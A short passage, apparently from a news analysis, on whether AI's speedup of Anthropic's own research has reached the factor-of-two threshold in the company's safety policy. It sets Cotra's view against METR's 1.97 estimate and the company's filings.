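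Whether the speedup is slightly under or slightly over two matters because, according to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that the speedup was not yet a factor of two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, while the company said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" it. An index whose estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method, can't settle that disagreement.
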